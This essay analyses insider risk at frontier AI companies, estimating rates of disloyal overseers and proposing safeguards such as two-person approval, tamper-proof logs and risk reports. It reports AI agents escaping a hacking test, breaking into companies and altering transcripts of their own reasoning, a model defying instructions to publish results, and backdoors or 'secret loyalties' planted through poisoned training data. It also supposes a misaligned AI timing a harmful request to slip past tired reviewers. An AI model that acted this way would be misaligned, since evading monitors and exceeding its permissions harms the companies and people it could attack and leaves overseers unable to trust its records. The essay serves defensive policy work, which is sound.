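Google DeepMind's rules refer to a five-level security scale from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably resist, and insiders first appear at the third, alongside criminal syndicates. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended security at about the second level for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and at the third level or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. So under those rules, a model could be dangerous enough to need special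 protection without the company promising to protect it from its own staff.

Anthropic is the most explicit about which insiders its security standard does not cover. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter security standard to a new model, it amended the standard to exclude employees compromised by a foreign state and "sophisticated" insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard covers employees without such access, whom Anthropic calls "basic" insiders. Most people who guard the weights or approve other people's access to them would therefore count as sophisticated insiders.

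Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then, but its Risk Report of February 2026 still put sophisticated insiders out of scope. When it introduced the stricter standard, however, the company said that two people had to authorise access to the weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might set off an alarm. These measures protect against theft, but they would not stop an overseer from approving an AI agent's harmful request or closing the alert that followed.

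## How far the record carries over to AI overseers

AI companies have been worth spying on and sabotaging for only a few years, and one conviction is not enough to show how often their overseers will go wrong. Any estimate has to rely on the rate among people in other jobs, and it changes a great deal depending on which people are chosen.

### One overseer in many classes

An engineer who approves requests for access to an AI company's model weights resembles people in several groups, and no fact about her determines which group's rate to use. Like an American with a security clearance, she guards something a foreign government would pay for. Like a trader, she works for a private company in a hurry, among colleagues who assume she is honest. She is also a software engineer in a city where people change employers often, and a few take files with them.

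Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many of them used to think it troubled only people who define probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including the view that a probability is somebody's degree of belief. He divided the problem into two parts. The first is what the engineer's true probability of betrayal is, and he thought this puzzle disappears once we accept that every probability depends on a condition. She has one probability given that she holds a sensitive post and another given that she is a software engineer, but no unconditional probability. Hájek conceded that the second part, which is practical, remains, since whoever decides how closely to guard the weights still has to pick a condition.

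### An estimate for 200 overseers

Suppose a company employs 200 overseers for ten years, or 2,000 person-years. The table shows the chance that at least one of them turns against the company, for three yearly rates per person.

| Yearly rate per person | Expected number | Chance of at least one | What the rate would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | Overseers turn about as often as the known cases suggest for cleared Americans and airline pilots |
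| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% | They turn at about twice the rate at which courts have convicted FBI agents of spying |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | They turn at more than a hundred times the known rate for cleared Americans |

Using the lowest rate assumes that AI companies vet and watch their overseers about as well as the American government does its cleared staff, and that foreign intelligence services try no harder to recruit those overseers. It also assumes that nearly all the spies are known, which is doubtful.

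The AI industry's own record points very weakly towards the middle rate. The leading companies don't publish how many people hold sensitive technical posts, but a guess is 20,000 over the past five years. Linwei Ding would then be one convicted insider in 100,000 person-years. Adding the ByteDance intern and Abdulrahman Alfozan would triple the rate, but that would treat an accusation and an untried charge as facts. Ding also stole designs, which is probably more common than helping a dangerous model past its safeguards. And people look at this group because it has had incidents, which inflates the rate.

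At the highest rate, the roughly four million Americans with clearances would produce about 400 new spies and leakers a year, but an average of two a year have come to light. Overseers could still become spies or leakers at the highest rate if several hostile states worked hard to recruit a small group of them, or if many came to believe that their employer was endangering the world. There is no evidence of either at present.

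A disaster is less likely than a disloyal overseer, because the overseer must also attempt one and succeed. Many known spies passed on little or nothing. If one disloyal overseer in five attempted a disaster and one attempt in five succeeded, the ten-year chance of disaster would be about 0.8 per cent at the highest rate and 0.08 per cent at the middle one. Both fractions are invented, and nobody has data to replace them.

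These figures are for one company. If five companies each had 200 overseers, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 was disloyal would be about 10 per cent at the middle rate and 63 per cent at the highest.

### Why overseers may be more dangerous

The figure of 200 people may be too high, because far fewer make the decisions that matter most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' disclosures about who still checks their AI agents. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts. A few senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, make the final decisions to train, deploy or release a model. With ten people instead of 200, the chance that one is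 disloyal falls by a factor of about twenty, but each can do more harm and fewer colleagues can stop him.

One insider can also affect a great many users. Someone who corrupted a coding model could put faults into the software of every company that used it, whereas Nick Leeson ruined one bank. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The number stayed about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. An outsider can try this by putting text on the public internet, but can't tell whether it will survive the company's filters. The data for the later stages of training are mostly private, so corrupting them usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first.

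Rival states have a motive to recruit such people. Martin and Mercer think insiders could do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, warns that one insider could steal years of research in minutes and that commercial background checks are not enough. It cites North Korean operatives who have obtained IT jobs at American companies. The paper discloses that some of its writers work for firms that sell security services to AI companies.

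There is little public evidence that spies have succeeded at AI companies. No known insider case at an AI company has ended in an espionage conviction that stood, and as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But Ana Montes spied for about 15 years before anyone caught her, and AI companies have not been major targets for that long. If a state had placed a good spy in one of them in 2022, that spy could plausibly still be undetected.

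Overseers may also have access to dangerous tools. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test, according to Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*. The article also reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring that covers the public versions. These incidents show that companies run powerful models without protections, and they show what such models can do. There is no public case of an employee deliberately using one against somebody.

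An AI could also influence the overseer. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. The eight researchers surveyed for the paper considered most of its scenarios for persuasion inside AI companies realistic but disagreed about which were riskiest.

Finally, the law may deter an overseer less than it deters a spy. Banerjee and Aarne write that American espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but that courts have apparently never tested whether computer-crime law covers an employee who uses his authorised access to corrupt a model. Authorised access helped the two men at the Surry nuclear plant escape several charges.

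### Executives who can override the controls

Nearly everyone in the older record had superiors who could have stopped him. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on a model's integrity and insiders as "moderately likely", and among insiders they single out executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that ought to question it. The temptation would be greatest if his company suddenly got far ahead of its rivals. He might then have staff give the model a "secret loyalty", so that it served his interests in many situations without a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not yet capable of this kind of scheming but may be soon.

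These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements, and there is no public evidence that an AI executive has corrupted a model in this way. Banerjee and Aarne offer Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as precedents. The leaders of Theranos and Enron mostly deceived investors about products and accounts, rather than planting a hidden behaviour in a product. Volkswagen is a much closer precedent because its cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on the road. A company could likewise sell a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. Such a scheme needs engineers, as Volkswagen's did, and some of them may refuse or talk.

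Banerjee and Aarne also point out that junior engineers handle the training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives do. Supervisors can at least restrict what these engineers have access to, but nobody inside a company can easily restrict its chief executive's access. We can infer almost nothing about chief executives from the known rates for spies and pilots.

### Why harm may be easier to catch or undo

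In some ways, AI overseers are easier to monitor than past operators, because most of what they do passes through a computer that can record it. Robert Hanssen read about Soviet sources in an unmonitored file room, but a computer can log every alert an overseer looks at and every transfer they approve.

In a commentary comparing rogue traders with AI agents, McCallum observes that trading desks also have many electronic audit trails, and that determined traders still found loopholes. Jérôme Kerviel falsified some records, and staff closed the alerts that other records triggered. Logs therefore reduce the risk only if the overseer can't alter them and somebody else reads them. Outsiders don't know how many AI companies meet either condition. A researcher whom Gioino quotes says the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks and change transcripts of their own reasoning.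 An employee with administrator rights might find that easier than the agents did.

Software could read all the logs of 200 people, which no security department has time to do. But the monitoring that companies have described publicly covers AI agents, not staff, and its results are mixed. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing before the break-in. Alan Chan, a policy researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Staff may be harder to monitor than agents, because they can plan a crime where the software can't monitor them. There is no published test of how often such software catches a disloyal employee, and most of the people it flagged would be innocent. The alerts would also have to go to someone other than the overseers they concern.

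The strongest of these differences is probably that many harmful decisions at an AI company can wait or be reversed. Andreas Lubitz needed only ten minutes to crash his plane, and nobody could undo it. When an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions and published its test results on GitHub, the company withdrew it, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use, according to Transformer. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each performs. Banerjee and Aarne say crude tampering with the weights would therefore show up as a sudden drop in performance, and the company could go back to an earlier copy. They are more worried about somebody who corrupts the training data or replaces the whole model with one trained elsewhere. A checksum, a short code calculated from the weights, would expose a replacement if somebody compared it with the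 original model's.

Other harms are permanent. OpenAI could withdraw its model but not the test results the model had posted. If somebody steals the weights, the developer can't recall them, which is why Delaney and colleagues treat theft as different in kind from sabotage and misuse. Delay also costs money. The handoff report by Pistillo and colleagues quotes Anthropic as saying that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to shorten the wait, and a stronger one if its rivals already have.

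The combined effect of these differences can't be calculated precisely. Recruitment by rival states would raise the number of overseers who turn, while logs and delays mostly reduce the share who succeed. A yearly rate of 1 in 100,000 seems a fair starting point for people hostile states have reason to approach. The lowest rate looks optimistic for them, and a company would be wise to check whether its plans would also work at the highest rate.

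### Designing for a disloyal overseer

Some people would conclude that every oversight scheme should assume an overseer may be disloyal. The best argument for this conclusion is that it doesn't depend much on the rate. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the chances of success are those invented above. The expected loss over ten years would be about $8 million at the lowest rate, $80 million at the middle one and $800 million at the highest. Even the smallest sum would pay for separating duties and keeping a log that overseers can't edit. A company may still spend too little, because most of the cost of a disaster would fall on other people.

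The same precautions also protect against people who are not overseers. In a hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company. A rule that stops a disloyal engineer from acting alone would also stop a spy who had only that engineer's password. It would also help an honest overseer if a gang held her family hostage, because she could truthfully say that she could not meet its demands alone.

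AI agents ask for approval constantly, so requiring a second person for every request would double the delay that companies already want to remove. Companies could easily respond by letting an AI system approve the requests instead, so strict rules for all decisions might leave fewer decisions with people. Constant suspicion also does harm, as the CIA's hunt for a mole showed.

Requiring a second approval works best for the few actions that nobody can reverse or that would stop everyone else from seeing what is happening: copying the weights, releasing a model, changing the data or instructions used in training, and switching off monitoring or logs. Executives should need that approval as much as engineers do. Applying the rule to executives is the hardest part to arrange, because they usually decide whether to adopt it.

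### Putting error first

Others would say that disloyalty is a distraction because tired and complacent overseers do more harm. Most of the public record of AI incidents supports them. Nobody has suggested that the staff who ran OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without safeguards wanted the models to hack anyone. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against the reasoning they write out, affecting three models. Monitors read that reasoning, and such training may teach a model to write only what looks harmless. The handoff report by Pistillo and colleagues describes reviewers who face so much AI-written work that they must either approve it without proper checking or leave the checking to more AI. Companies themselves have reported that teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

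Aviation also gives some support. Investigators have attributed four of the hundreds of fatal airliner accidents since 1980 to a pilot's deliberate act. But as airlines made accidents rarer, deliberate crashes became a larger share of those that remained. The co-pilot who crashed flight 9525 kept the captain out with a locked cockpit door that had been designed as a safety measure. An organisation that works only on preventing mistakes may end up with betrayal as its main remaining problem.

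How much mistakes and betrayals each matter depends on how often they lead to disaster. Suppose overseers make 1,000 serious mistakes for every betrayal, and one betrayal in 25 ends in disaster. If one mistake in 1,000 also ends in disaster, mistakes cause 25 times as many disasters as betrayals. If only one in 100,000 does, betrayals cause four times as many as mistakes. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The claim that mistakes do more harm is therefore unproven for the worst incidents, though it is well supported for ordinary ones.

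Mistakes are less often disastrous than betrayals mainly because they happen at random, while a disloyal person chooses the moment. A misaligned AI could remove this difference by timing its requests to exploit mistakes. If it sent its one harmful request late on a Friday, after a thousand harmless ones, an honest reviewer who missed it would do as much damage as a disloyal one who approved it on purpose. This is a good reason to address lapses first, since a company has to deal with them anyway and they would then matter more. But addressing lapses isn't enough, because better training and shorter shifts do nothing about a reviewer who wants the request to go through.

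### The AI as the insider

A third view is that the insider to worry about is the AI itself. In their memorandum on misaligned AI, Pistillo and colleagues point out that American rules on insider threats mostly refer to "a person", so agencies have programmes for watching their staff but nothing comparable for models. They suggest that this gap alone may make the risk from models higher than the risk from people.

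Later figures strengthen the argument. According to the handoff report, Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. AI agents broke into several companies in 2026. That year, a court convicted one human insider from an AI company for a theft he began in 2022.

Some of the best older safeguards also work less well for AI agents than for staff, because copies of one model have the same weights and are likely to share the same faults. The two-person rule depends on the two being unlikely to fail together, so having one copy check another adds little protection. A model from a different developer would be a better check. McCallum suggests something like compulsory leave for AI agents, in which the company regularly wipes an agent's memory or replaces the agent. That would interrupt a scheme the agent had developed on the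 job, but a replacement with the same weights would bring back any fault that came from training.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model which misbehaves in a staged test may not do so in real use. Martin and Mercer add that an output which looks like calculated deceit may be the unintended result of an ambiguous instruction. This affects how the risk should be described more than how large it is, because Hugging Face was broken into regardless of what the attacking models "intended". It matters more that people had chosen to run those models without safeguards. Apollo Research, which published both the memorandum and the handoff report, specialises in testing models for scheming, so it has a professional interest in the subject. Its figures come from companies' voluntary statements.

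Even if the AI is the most likely traitor, the record of human traitors remains relevant because a person still has to read the alert and stop the model. Human and AI insiders can also work together. Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model creates an AI insider that may keep working after he has left the company.

The people who pose the risk may change, though. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed most of the execution of research to AI, and much of the reviewing, but that people still set the direction and make the final decisions. They report that companies expect AI systems to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028, a forecast that may prove too optimistic. If AI comes to do most of the reviewing too, there will be fewer ordinary reviewers to bribe or deceive. The human risk will then lie mostly with the senior people who decide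 what the agents may do, and the older cases are least informative about them.

### What companies would have to disclose

Delaney and colleagues propose that companies write a risk report for their riskiest internal model, every three months and within 14 days of a change that undermines the previous one. Each report would argue that using the model inside the company is acceptably safe, and include the best arguments against that conclusion. For insiders, the company would provide three kinds of evidence:

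- Means: experiments on how much more the internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- Motive: background checks for high-risk posts, every known breach of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm, how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it has flagged.
- Opportunity: how many people can use, alter or copy each model, how many have versions with weaker safety filters, whether the company logs and analyses what they do, and which operations need more than one person's approval.

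They also want companies to say whether staff can confidentially report being pressured, and whether security tests include an insider with a state's help. The Northern Bank managers could have used a confidential reporting channel if the gang had approached them before taking their families hostage.

A low number of flagged people could mislead, because a company that never looks will also flag nobody. Delaney and colleagues count a low number as evidence that the risk is small, alongside thorough vetting and strong deterrence. A company with 200 overseers would remove between 60 and 80 people over ten years if it matched the rate at which American commanders removed people from nuclear-weapons duty. Those commanders were dealing with many young recruits and a drug problem, so an AI company should expect fewer. But a regulator who saw that a company had flagged nobody would still need to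 ask how many concerns staff had raised and what the company did to check them.

The laws require much less than this. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Transformer, neither sets a minimum standard for what a company must say. Companies file quarterly summaries privately with a California emergency office, where a single adviser reviews them but cannot make a company change anything. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

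Delaney and colleagues would keep the evidence on insiders confidential, and they acknowledge that almost everything would then depend on the regulator's ability to judge what it receives. A company could safely publish some facts, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether outsiders have tested its controls. The handoff report similarly proposes that companies tell the American government how much review and decision-making they have passed to AI. Its measures concern the agents, but a count of the people who still make the final decisions would also show how many overseers there are to worry about.

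None of these reports deals well with executives, because the people who approve a report are among those it should cover. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, and exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' systems while private specialists try to poison their models. Their proposed security standards would be voluntary, so an executive with something to hide could decline them. At companies that agree to an exercise, the testers could start with a chief executive's permissions, order a change that nobody should make, and see whether anyone refuses.
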